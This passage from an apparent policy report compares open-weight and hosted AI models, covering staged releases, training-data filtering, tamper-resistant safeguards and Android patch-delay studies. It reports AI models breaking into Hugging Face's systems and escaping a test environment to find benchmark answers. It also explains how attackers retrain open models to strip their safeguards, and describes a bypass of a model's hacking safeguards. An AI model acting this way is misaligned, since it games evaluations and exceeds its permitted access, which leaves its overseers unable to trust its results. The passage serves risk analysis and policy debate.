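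Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Staff used it to reconstruct the order of events, identify the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company's systems, whereas using a hosted service would have meant sending them outside.

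Five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack. The company had been testing their hacking ability with the usual safeguards reduced, and they broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. In Ng's view, the episode favoured open models because closed models had carried out the attack, other closed models had refused to help, and an open model had assisted the defence.

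The refusals support his case better than the attack does. OpenAI failed to contain a model during an internal test, and a developer that planned to publish its weights could make the same mistake. OpenAI was also able to deactivate and encrypt the unreleased prototype afterwards because nobody else had a copy.

Staged rollout guards against faulty updates, so it doesn't address the refusals. The providers had set one rule for everybody and had no quick way to recognise a legitimate exception. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted security users, so a hosted provider can solve part of the problem. But the vetting has to happen before the emergency, and the provider still decides who qualifies. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models let his staff work "without asking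 anyone's permission". But attackers can download GLM-5.2 on the same terms, and Delangue's business depends on open models. Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion than Ng. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Changes without notice

Even a harmless update can cause problems if the developer doesn't announce it. A company that builds a customer-service tool on a hosted model writes its instructions around that model's behavior, such as how long its answers are or how readily it refuses. If the developer changes that behavior without warning, the tool may start failing, and the company's engineers may spend days looking for a fault in their own code. OpenAI admitted that it did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be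 subtle, and that its release notes said too little about what had changed. It promised to explain even small updates in future.

Researchers have a harder problem, because they may not discover the change at all. A psychologist who spent the last week of April 2025 measuring how often ChatGPT agreed with users' mistaken beliefs would have tested three versions of GPT-4o under the same name. The week began with the old model. The flattering model replaced it when the rollout arrived on Thursday or Friday, a corrective prompt was added late on Sunday, and the old model was back by the following Tuesday. An average over those days would not describe any one version, and another laboratory could not repeat the study.

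With open weights, the psychologist could keep the exact file, and other laboratories could run it years later. A pinned version gives a hosted customer some of the same stability until the developer retires it. But keeping a model unchanged also preserves its flaws. A researcher studying sycophancy needs the flattering model to stay the same, even though someone relying on it for advice about an eating disorder needs it to change.

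## The case for settling safety before the weights are released

Some people accept published weights only if the safety work comes first, because the developer can't patch downloaded copies. The model therefore has to be safe enough at release, with a margin for dangers that nobody has found yet.

On this view, the more dangerous a model could be, the less open it should be. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, would grant openness "in proportion to demonstrated safety". CFG's *Beyond the binary* would keep most models free to download. A more dangerous model with clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers, much as the UK Biobank gives medical data only to approved users who can keep it secure. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, without receiving the weights. CFG accepts that some future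 models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

The scheme protects people only if most leading developers follow it. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4, a hosted model, might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open R1 model, updated that May, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure what Anthropic was testing for, as CFG points out, so R1 may not have been as dangerous. CFG complains more broadly that one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous to release.

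### How large the margin should be

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) try to work out how cautious a developer should be. They work for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models.

They consider four things. The deployment environment is where people run the model and who supervises them. Threat sources are the people or accidents that could lead to harm. Enabling capability means the skills that a harm depends on, especially those that attackers currently lack. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover. It is greater, for example, if companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences.

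The danger a release creates depends on the environment, the threat sources and the capability, while resilience determines how much of that danger a society can absorb. Publishing the weights makes the environment less predictable and gives every kind of attacker access at once. Suppose a hosted model and an open one are equally good at finding weaknesses in a water company's software. Only the hosted model's developer can vet users, watch for abuse and close accounts, so Tse and colleagues would treat the open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability.

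They would also measure that skill in an open model by how much help a well-equipped group could get after retraining it, whereas for a hosted model they would measure how much help people can get with its safeguards running. Most people couldn't retrain an open model themselves, but one professional team can remove the safeguards and post the result for everyone else.

OpenAI ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss, retraining it with hacking puzzles and with biology tasks that used a web browser. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the retrained model did worse than o3, a hosted model that was below the "High" level for biological risk. A test like this can underestimate the danger if real attackers have better methods or data than the testers.

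Tse and colleagues then sort models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should hold back a red one. Tse and colleagues prefer a "holistic judgment" to a formula for assigning zones, so two careful developers could disagree about the same model. Z.ai also has a commercial interest in how strictly developers apply the framework. Resilience is especially hard to judge, because published weights reach every country, including those least able to cope with an attack.

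Each new release may look acceptable because it adds little to what people can already download, but after ten such releases the total increase in danger could be large. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the trend from time to time as well as each model on its own.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Training a model to refuse a request usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Data filtering tries to keep the knowledge out from the start. The developer picks a subject, such as making a virus more dangerous, finds documents about it in the training text, deletes them and trains the model on the rest. To save money, the developer can run a quick check on every document and a slower one only on those the quick check flags. Someone who later wants the model's help with the subject has to teach it the subject, because removing a refusal would expose little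 knowledge.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this and other safeguards. The best-known experiment is Deep Ignorance (2025), which shares several authors with the review. Its team filtered out text related to biological threats, trained language models on the rest, and then tried to undo the protection by retraining. The models resisted thousands of steps of retraining, where each step adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. It also removed many harmless documents, although Tse and colleagues report no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

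Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack requiring thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The largest open models cost much more to retrain. An attacker also needs suitable training material, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. In the Deep Ignorance experiment, a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a text containing the answer, such as a scientific paper. The attacker would have to find the right text first, and a model that knows no biology might be worse at finding it, as a person would be. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

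Filtering has also worked better for some developers and subjects than for others. OpenAI's researchers found one version ineffective on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole field of science can give lasting protection, but filtering out a narrow topic or examples of a general tendency, such as rudeness, does not. GPT-4o's flattery was a general tendency, so filtering would probably have done little about it.

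### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers can also try to protect a model after its main training. In one method, the developer simulates an attack by retraining a copy of the model on harmful examples, measures how much of the dangerous ability returns, and adjusts the original so that the same attack works less well. The developer repeats this many times. Another method, called unlearning, trains the model to perform badly on a dangerous subject while keeping its other abilities.

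Neither method has held up well. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can undo the protection from standard methods within dozens of training steps. Researchers who design stronger defences often report that these withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other teams attack the same defences, the best survive only several hundred steps. One step can use many examples, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Casper and colleagues put more trust in the outside tests. The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

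A more basic problem is that unlearning can leave dangerous knowledge in the model. Tse and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the effects of leading methods. Those examples can't have taught the model a dangerous subject, so the knowledge must still have been there.

Weak safeguards also matter for people with no bad intentions. A clinic that retrains an open model on its own appointment records may weaken the model's safety training without noticing. Tse and colleagues also report that the larger a model is, the more its dangerous abilities increase without its safeguards.

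A newer idea is to put a dangerous skill in a separate part of the model during training and leave that part out of the published file. The developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for approved users. Anthropic researchers described this method in July 2026, but so far it has worked only in small models.

Few developers reported using any of these methods in 2025. Casper and colleagues checked the documents published with ten of that year's most downloaded model families. Documents for six families mentioned selecting training data for safety, though some were describing later safety training. Only OpenAI reported testing what happened when its model, gpt-oss, was retrained to be harmful. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or a staged release, although developers may do more than they report.

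### Service first, weights later

At least two Chinese companies have since adopted staged release. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before giving others API access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised on its Kimi website to release the weights by 4 November. They were on Hugging Face by the following day, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

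The delay lets the developer learn from real use while it can still change the model. This helps most with flaws that show up quickly in ordinary conversations. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery about two days after the update reached everyone. A developer that found a similar problem during a 12-day hosted stage could retrain the model or postpone releasing the weights.

Rarer flaws need much longer. Suppose users have the same chance of finding a flaw each day and take m days on average. The probability that a delay of d days catches it is

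$$P = 1 - e^{-d/m}$$

If a flaw takes three days to find on average, delaying the release by 12 days would give the developer about a 98% chance of catching it. If it takes 60 days on average, that chance falls to 18%, and the developer would have to wait about 138 days for a 90% chance.

Some dangers won't appear however long the developer waits to release the weights. People who plan to remove a model's safeguards have little reason to reveal their methods on a monitored service when they can wait for the weights. Ordinary users of the service also can't change the weights, so they won't discover how the model behaves after retraining. The developer has to test this itself, give outside testers fuller access, or let customers retrain the hosted model. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer who allows such retraining before an open release wouldn't want to block harmful training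 data, because it needs to see how people might misuse the model.

Finding a problem helps only if the developer is willing to change its plans. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the previous model, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot planned to publish the weights four days after the assessment, according to Forkast (2026), leaving almost no time to retrain and retest the model.

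The same assessment gave some support for going ahead with the release. K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. On a test of exploiting software flaws, it scored 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). For an open-weight release, these capability results matter more than the failed safeguards, which an attacker could have removed anyway. But in August, after the planned release date for the weights, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping from a test environment and looking up a benchmark's answers online.

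Developers could also publish most of a model and keep the rest on their servers, so that nobody can run the model without connecting to them. Casper and colleagues regard this as a possible step before full release. However, attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small, at least in the small models researchers have tested. Constant communication with the server also slows the model down.

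### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot combined the staged release of K3.1 Pro with data filtering. It had noticed that the model's hacking ability kept rising during the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to teach it. According to Maier's summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company attributed the rise to security material in the general training data and to practice tasks that involved security work. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

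The company then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. Its test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's results for both versions and two other open models.

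| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filtering | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. One likely reason is that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and removing security material from the new training data could not remove what K3 had already learned. Deep Ignorance, by contrast, filtered the data before training began.

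The benefit looks even smaller from an attacker's point of view, because DeepSeek's open model already solved 85.7% of the tasks by Moonshot's count. Publishing the unfiltered Kimi would have raised the best score among these open models by 4.8 points, while the filtered version left it unchanged. Moonshot ran the test in-house, and outsiders can't repeat it. The results also describe only the model as released, and an attacker could retrain it on the missing material or allow it more than three attempts.

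According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot aims not to release weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a narrower commitment than making the model harmless. Moonshot rates K3.1 Pro as less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's later tests broadly fit that claim. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filtered Kimi matched a model Anthropic had released in June, about five months before Moonshot published its weights. No open-weight model had reached this level before. The comparison used three new simulated networks with stronger defences, and neither model completed AISI's hardest one.

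AISI published its results about five weeks after the weights came out, too late to affect the release. The results also show a weakness in Moonshot's rule. A limit tied to closed models rises whenever those models improve, whether or not society has become better at coping with attacks. Tse and colleagues' reasoning also implies that the skill limit should be lower for an open model than for a closed one, and trailing closed models by a few months doesn't guarantee that.

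### The cost to defenders

Removing security knowledge from a model also makes it less useful for protecting computers. A hospital's technicians may need to know whether an attacker could exploit a flaw before taking a system offline to repair it. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Hugging Face relied on an open model in July, when hosted models refused to analyse the attack on its servers.

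The security researcher Joshua Saxe opposes restrictions on cyber ability in both open and closed models. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before they release it. Attackers can take an open model, remove its safety training and add the skills they want. If that is right, filtering may do more harm to a hospital that uses the model as released than to a criminal group that can retrain it.

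Saxe's argument is weaker for attackers who lack the skill or money to retrain a very large model, since filtering reduces the help they get. Defenders with vetted access can also use a stronger hosted model. Ideally a developer would remove the ability to attack and keep the ability to repair, but both abilities depend on understanding how software fails. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem for filtering.

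The trade-off is easier in biology. Few organisations need a model on their own machines that contains detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous, and researchers who need that knowledge could apply for access to a hosted model. Defenders would also gain less from having the same knowledge as attackers, because vaccines take a long time to develop.

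## How long security fixes take to reach phones

Phones are the best-measured case of a fix that must pass through many companies. A flaw in Android, Google's operating system, can affect phones from hundreds of manufacturers. Google dates each set of fixes, phones show the date of their latest set, and several large manufacturers and carriers announce their updates. Researchers can therefore follow a fix from one company to the next, which is much harder with AI models.

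### From the chip maker to the owner

Several companies write the software on an Android phone. Google publishes the core operating system. A chip maker such as Qualcomm supplies the processors that run the phone and connect it to networks, and the software that controls them. The phone's manufacturer combines the chip maker's software with Google's and adds its own features. A mobile carrier may then ask for changes and run its own tests.

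A security fix usually passes through several companies before it reaches a phone. If someone finds a flaw in a chipset's modem, the chip maker writes a correction and sends it to phone manufacturers. Each manufacturer works out which of its phones use that chipset, then builds and tests an update for them. The carrier may have to approve the update, which then goes out in batches. When the flaw is in Android itself, Google writes the correction and lists it in an Android Security Bulletin. Google began publishing these bulletins monthly in August 2015.

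Manufacturers have many variations of each security update to test. *50 Shades of Support* (Acar, Tuncay and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Samsung needs about 20,000 per update to cover its combinations of model, country and carrier.

The companies also differ in how much they want to update old phones. *TREBLE* (Yim, Malchev and colleagues, 2019) rates this desire as high for Google, medium for manufacturers and low for chip makers. The ranking favors Google, where Yim, Malchev and colleagues worked, but the reasoning is plausible. A chip maker earns money when its newest chips go into new phones, so it has less reason to maintain software for older chips.

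Apple's updates take a shorter route because Apple designs the iPhone, its main processor and its operating system, and sends updates directly to owners. In slides on their 2015 Android research, Thomas and colleagues suggested that Apple's model is more secure, but only as a hypothesis, and good measurements are still scarce. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (Klischies, Mackensen and Moonsamy, 2024) cites earlier work in which Microsoft and Apple had a fix ready on the day of publication for 76–78% of flaws in their operating systems. That figure isn't specific to iPhones, and it doesn't show when owners installed the fixes.

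Google's Pixel phones allow a closer comparison, because they run Android but get their updates directly from Google. Acar and colleagues found that all 20 Pixel models in their data received every monthly update without delay. They dated each update by when Google built it, which may be slightly before owners could install it. Google also had far fewer models to update than Samsung, which had 275 devices in the same data, so direct delivery is probably not the only reason Pixel updates were prompt.

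### Exposure before monthly updates

The first large measurement, *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (Thomas, Beresford and Rice, 2015), covers the years before monthly bulletins. Volunteers installed an app on 20,400 devices, and it recorded each device's Android version every day. The researchers compared these versions with a list of 11 critical flaws that affected Android phones regardless of manufacturer.

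Between July 2011 and July 2015, an average of 87.7% of the devices were exposed to at least one of the flaws. The figure excludes devices that might have received a fix without a change in their Android version number. Exposed devices were not necessarily attacked. The devices received an average of only 1.26 updates a year. Thomas and colleagues concluded that manufacturers were the main bottleneck, ahead of Google, the carriers and the owners.

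Thomas and colleagues compared the situation to a "market for lemons", an economics term that comes from used cars. Only the seller knows whether a used car is faulty, so buyers won't pay extra for a good one and sellers have little reason to offer it. Similarly, a manufacturer knows whether it will keep updating a phone, but customers can't tell when they buy it. The researchers tried to correct this by scoring manufacturers out of ten. LG scored highest of the manufacturers, with 3.97, while the Nexus phones that Google developed with other manufacturers scored 5.17.

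Some phones stayed exposed for years to a flaw that let an attacker on the same network insert malicious code into an app. Google released a fix in December 2012, but 25.7% of the phones connecting to its app store were still vulnerable in June 2015. This fix was unusually awkward because app developers also had to change their apps.

### The wait at each stage

Some fixes exist long before Google lists them in its Android security bulletins. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (Farhang, Kirdan and colleagues, 2019) examined 2,470 flaws listed in the bulletins between August 2015 and January 2019. Many were in code from Qualcomm or from Linux, the open-source system underneath Android. On average, Qualcomm's fixes appeared in a bulletin 308 days after Qualcomm finished them, and Linux's fixes appeared after 325 days. Manufacturers could install Qualcomm's fixes without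 waiting for Google, so some phones may have received them sooner.

Chip makers can be slow to write the fix too. Klischies and colleagues measured how long chip makers took to produce a patch after an outside researcher reported a flaw. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days before they publish. Samsung, which makes chips as well as phones, met that deadline for 47% of flaws, and Qualcomm for 20%. Qualcomm took 348 days to patch 95% of its reported flaws. Chip makers did not patch more severe flaws faster.

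In *Deploying Android Security Updates* (2020), Jones, Yen and colleagues measured the next two stages using nearly 1,900 announcements from the four largest US carriers, covering 274 phone models from August 2015 to December 2019. The median announcement came 24 days after Google's bulletin, and this delay barely changed over the four years.

Jones and colleagues used records from a social network's app, which showed a phone's software version at each visit, to see when phones installed the updates. They matched about 877,000 regularly used phones to the carriers' announcements, and the median phone changed version 11 days after an announcement. Much of that time was probably not the owner's fault. Manufacturers seemed to release updates in batches over about two weeks, and people opened the app only every six days on average, so a phone could have updated days before the change appeared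 in the records.

However, the researchers matched each change of version to the most recent announcement before it. If an owner installed an update 45 days after it was announced, but the carrier had announced another one 15 days before the installation, the researchers would have recorded a delay of 15 days. The 11-day figure may therefore understate how long owners took to install updates.

The 24-day figure also applies only to well-supported phones. Acar and colleagues gathered about 367,000 update records from 2014 to 2023, covering 599 devices in 97 countries. Samsung typically gives its more expensive phones monthly updates at first, then moves them to quarterly and later twice-yearly updates. Its updates for phones on monthly support came out an average of 25 days after the matching Google fixes. The delay rose to 42 days on quarterly support and 62 days on twice-yearly support.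 Samsung supplied 97% of the records, so these figures describe Samsung much better than Android as a whole.

The number and speed of updates also varied by country. Samsung phones on monthly support in Luxembourg, Russia, Switzerland, Uzbekistan and India received about 38 updates over roughly three years, around 20 days after Google's fixes. Phones with the same support in Honduras, Costa Rica, Paraguay, Ecuador and Jamaica received 15 to 17 updates, around 50 days after Google's fixes.

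Sending updates through a carrier adds another company to the chain, which can cause a long delay but doesn't always. Jones and colleagues found that the median delay for Motorola phones was 10 days on T-Mobile and 37 on AT&T. But in the US, Samsung's carrier versions got their updates about four days earlier than its unlocked ones. In Acar and colleagues' worldwide data, the delay was 29 days for carrier versions on monthly support and 26 for other versions. The delay seems to depend on how much testing the carrier wants and how well it works with the manufacturer.

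### Phones that never get the fix

A manufacturer can have a short average delay because it releases very few updates. Xiaomi's updates came out an average of 32 days after Google's fixes, but the average Xiaomi device in Acar and colleagues' data received only three security updates over 170 days. Two regional versions of Oppo's Reno4 had delays of under ten days but received only two updates each.

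Jones and colleagues found that the average US phone model received about 35% of the monthly security bulletins it could have had. Older models received updates less often, with a sharp drop at about three years old. When an old phone did get an update, it arrived about as quickly as one for a new phone. Manufacturers apparently save money by skipping updates for old phones.

Even phones listed for monthly updates can go months without one. Samsung still listed the Galaxy Z Fold3 for monthly updates in 2023, but four US versions had received none for almost ten months. Acar and colleagues matched these phones to 142 flaws published since their last update, six of them critical. This may be an undercount, because they had found 11 flaws linked to the phone's chipset, whereas Klischies and colleagues, using more sources, found at least 131.

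Acar and colleagues estimate that the average phone has 76 known flaws three months after updates stop and 382 after two years. In *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates*, Deng, Acar and colleagues (2026) extended the research to 567,000 records from six manufacturers, running to 2024, and still found marked differences between manufacturers, device types and regions. About 90% of the flaws on unpatched phones were easy to exploit and needed no action from the owner, such as opening a file.

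Chipset flaws are especially hard to track. Klischies and colleagues combined data on 3,676 such flaws, 6,866 phone models and more than 16,000 updates. For flaws that an update did address, the median delay between the chip maker's announcement and a phone's update was 71 days (another passage in the paper gives 52), and one in twenty took more than 266 days. About 41% of the flaws that should already have had an update did not appear in any manufacturer's changelog, the list of what an update fixes. The counts behind this percentage are slightly inconsistent, but all of them put it close to two-fifths.

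Manufacturers may have fixed some of the 41% of chipset flaws without listing them, because many changelogs just refer to Google's bulletins, which omit most flaws in some companies' chips. The other 59% may still have been open on many phones, because Klischies and colleagues counted a flaw as addressed if just one phone model received the fix, even if hundreds of others did not.

A new phone update can also contain outdated software. In *Keep Me Updated*, Wen, Shen and Wuensche (2024) examined 13,901 firmware images, the complete software packages that manufacturers install on phones. They looked at the software that controls the graphics processor, which nearly every app uses. In 82% of the images, this software was older than a version already in use on another phone with the same graphics hardware. The median gap was 273 days. Xiaomi and Oppo devices received about one new version of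 this software in their lifetime, while Google's received six.

An old version isn't necessarily less safe than a new one. Wen and colleagues tested a recent version from Qualcomm and found 289 faults, some of which could crash an app or might let an attacker run code. The same test programs caused the same problems in all ten versions tested. Updating the phones would not have removed these faults because Qualcomm had not yet fixed them.

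### Why the figures differ

The studies start and stop the clock at different points.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farhang and colleagues | Qualcomm or Linux finishes a fix | Google lists it in a bulletin | 308 or 325 days (mean) |
| Klischies and colleagues | Chip maker announces a flaw | Manufacturer releases an update | 71 days (median) |
| Jones and colleagues | Google publishes a bulletin | Carrier announces an update | 24 days (median) |
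| Acar and colleagues | Google dates a set of fixes | Samsung releases an update | 25, 42 or 62 days (mean, by support schedule) |
| Jones and colleagues | Carrier announces an update | Phone appears with a new version | 11 days (median) |

The studies also measure different things. Jones and colleagues' 24 days is a median across announcements, so a phone model with a thousand owners counts as much as one with a million. Their 11 days is a median across version changes on individual phones. Where a study reports a mean, a few extreme cases can dominate it. The mean delay across all Samsung devices was 140 days, although 211 of the 256 devices had a mean below 70.

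The median total wait can differ from the sum of the two stages' medians, so medians of 24 and 11 days don't show that a typical phone waits 35 days. Suppose three phones wait 10, 24 and 90 days for the carrier's announcement, and then 40, 11 and 2 days for installation. The stage medians are 24 and 11 days, but the phones' total waits are 50, 35 and 92 days, so the median total is 50 days. Means can be added, provided that both stages cover the same phones.

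Skipped bulletins make the wait longer than the published median of 24 days, which measures only the newest bulletin in each update. Suppose a phone receives an update for every third monthly bulletin, which is close to the average Jones and colleagues found. When the update arrives, the fixes in the newest bulletin are 24 days old, those from the previous month are about 54 days old, and those from the month before are about 84 days old. If each bulletin contains the same number of fixes, the average wait is about 54 days, more than twice the published median.

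These delays exclude phones that never receive another update, so they are of little help in estimating u, the term in the exposure measure for the share that a fix never reaches.

### What has shortened the wait

Monthly bulletins gave manufacturers a schedule to follow and customers a date to check. Updates became much more frequent. Samsung phones received an average of 33 updates during their nearly three years of monthly support, compared with the 1.26 a year that Thomas and colleagues had measured across all Android devices. The delay for each update improved less consistently. It stayed flat at US carriers until 2019, while Xiaomi's fell from 163 days for the December 2018 fixes to 25 days in 2023.

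Google also redesigned Android to reduce the work each update needs. Before 2017, the core system and the chip maker's software depended on each other so closely that a manufacturer often had to rework both. Project Treble put a fixed, tested interface between them, so a manufacturer can now replace the core system without changing the chip maker's software. Yim and colleagues showed that the same core system could run on three phone models with chips from two companies.

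They also report that in May 2018, two months after Google released its first preview of Android 9, seven other manufacturers demonstrated a preview on phones they were already selling. The year before, only Google had done this. Previews of a new Android version don't show how fast owners got security fixes, but Jones and colleagues found that phones with Treble received security updates after an average of 19 days, compared with 26 for other phones. Treble phones are newer, but a phone's age had little effect on delays in this data, so the redesign probably explains some of the difference.

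Treble may have had the side effect of letting manufacturers leave the chip maker's software unchanged for years, since they can update Android without touching it. This would fit the old graphics software that Wen and colleagues found, although they did not test the explanation.

A later project, Mainline, lets Google update some parts of Android through its app store, without the manufacturer or carrier. By the time of Acar and colleagues' research, it covered 25 components. Fixes for other parts still have to go through the whole chain. Mainline also works only on phones with Android 10 or later, and 87% of the compatible phones that Jones and colleagues saw in 2019 were Google's own.

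Apple has also separated some of its fixes from full updates. In 2023 it introduced Rapid Security Responses, small patches for parts such as the Safari browser's engine that it could release between regular versions of iOS. Small patches are quicker to build and install, but they can still break things. Apple withdrew one in July 2023 because some websites stopped displaying properly, and owners who had installed it could remove it. Apple replaced the system with Background Security Improvements in iOS 26.1.

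The European Union's ecodesign regulation for phones and tablets, in force for new models since June 2025, gives manufacturers four months to offer a security update. The four months normally start when the operating system's updated source code is publicly released. The regulation also provides for updates for at least five years after a model leaves the market. Four months is much longer than the typical delays in these studies, so the deadline should matter most for the slowest phones. The five-year rule may help more, since many phones stop receiving updates.

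Google moved most Android fixes to a slower schedule in 2025. Google (2018) had called monthly updates best and an update every 90 days the minimum. According to Android Enterprise's *Change in cadence of Android Security Bulletins* (2025), full bulletins have come out only in March, June, September and December since September 2025. In other months, Google lists only urgent flaws, such as those attackers are already using. Manufacturers may release the other fixes early.

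The new schedule, which Android Authority calls a "Risk-Based Update System", gives manufacturers fewer fixes to handle each month. According to Slashdot's *Google Shifts Android Security Updates To Risk-Based Triage System*, Google's bulletins listed no flaws in July 2025, six in August and 119 in September. Manufacturers now get several months' private notice of the quarterly fixes, up from 30 days.

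In *Google decides to significantly harm Android security to please lazy OEMs*, OSnews objects that manufacturers (OEMs) will appear to patch flaws promptly after waiting for months. The criticism of the measurement is sound. If Google gives a manufacturer a fix in June and publishes it in September, an update on publication day counts as having no delay, even though the owner has waited three months. Future studies that measure delay from the bulletin's publication could show an improvement while owners wait longer. The EU's deadline has a similar weakness if Google publishes the source code later. Whether owners are worse off overall depends on how many phones now get an update they would have missed, and Deng and colleagues' data end too early to show this.

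### When a fix helps attackers

Once a fix is published, attackers can compare the software before and after the update to find the lines that changed and work out what was wrong. They can then attack phones that don't have the update yet. Klischies and colleagues found a median gap of 182 days between the first and last phone models to receive a fix for the same chipset flaw. For most of that time, an attacker could buy one of the early phones, study its update and use what they learned to attack models still without the fix.

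Attackers are often faster than manufacturers. Jones and colleagues cite research showing that most exploits (working methods of attack) appear within two weeks of a flaw's publication, ten days before the median carrier announcement. Attackers also reuse old ideas. Acar and colleagues cite Google's finding that half of the previously unknown flaws used in real attacks between January and June 2022 were variants of flaws that companies had already patched.

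Some of these attackers are well funded. In 2023 Amnesty International reported that the spyware Predator could get into phones through flaws in Samsung's chipsets, without the owner doing anything. Amnesty advised people at risk to install updates as soon as they became available, but that advice doesn't help people whose phone manufacturer hasn't released a fix.

Keeping a fix secret until most phones can install it gives attackers less time to use it to find the flaw. But it also leaves everyone exposed to any attacker who already knows about the flaw, and the secret may leak because hundreds of companies share it. Google tries to balance these risks with a new schedule, releasing urgent fixes every month and holding the others back. A company that can update all copies of its software at once doesn't face this choice, because it can install the fix before describing the flaw.

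### What to expect from AI

The phone studies suggest that independent companies between the developer and the user will slow fixes for AI models. The number of companies should matter less than how much work each has to do. A cloud platform that runs a developer's model unchanged should usually add little delay. An app maker that has adjusted its product to one version of a model is more like a phone manufacturer and may take weeks or months. Delays should also vary widely between partners, as they do between carriers selling the same phone.

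Old model versions will probably stay in use for years, especially among people who download open weights. The share of copies that never receive a fix will probably be larger than it is for phones. Supported phones check for updates automatically and most owners eventually replace them, whereas a file of weights doesn't check for updates or wear out. Anyone who has customised a copy also has to rework their changes for the new version, much as manufacturers do for each Android update.

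Hosted models should avoid both problems and will probably get fixes even faster than Pixel phones, whose owners have to wait for a monthly update and install it. Pinned versions are the likely exception and will probably get fixes more slowly, like phones on a slower support schedule.

Fixes for AI models should not take as long to arrive as phone updates. Phone manufacturers spend much of their time adapting updates to different hardware and networks, but the same weights can run on many kinds of machine. Hardware would therefore be a weak reason for a cloud platform to take as long as a carrier to pass on a fix. A partner mostly has to check whether the new model still behaves well in its product, and automated tests could make that quick.

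Phone figures are also little help in predicting whether an AI fix will work. A correct change to a phone's code normally fixes the flaw on every phone that installs it, but a model patched against one dangerous prompt may still be vulnerable to others.

Making phone updates easier protects more people because nearly every owner wants the fix. Easier updates should also help with AI flaws that harm the user, but not with jailbreaks, which some users want to keep.

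## How fast a developer can fix a model it hosts

A developer that hosts its own model doesn't have to wait for chip makers or carriers, so most of the delay comes from its own decisions and engineering. It can respond to a flaw by stopping the model, which can take a few hours, or by repairing it, which can take weeks. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 provides dates for both.

### Shutting down Fable 5

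Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells its models through Bedrock, had found a way past the model's safeguards against hacking. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the bypass to White House officials that Thursday, during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Kahn (2026) writes in *‘Fix this code’* that it is unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, so it is not known how long Anthropic had to respond before the government stepped in.

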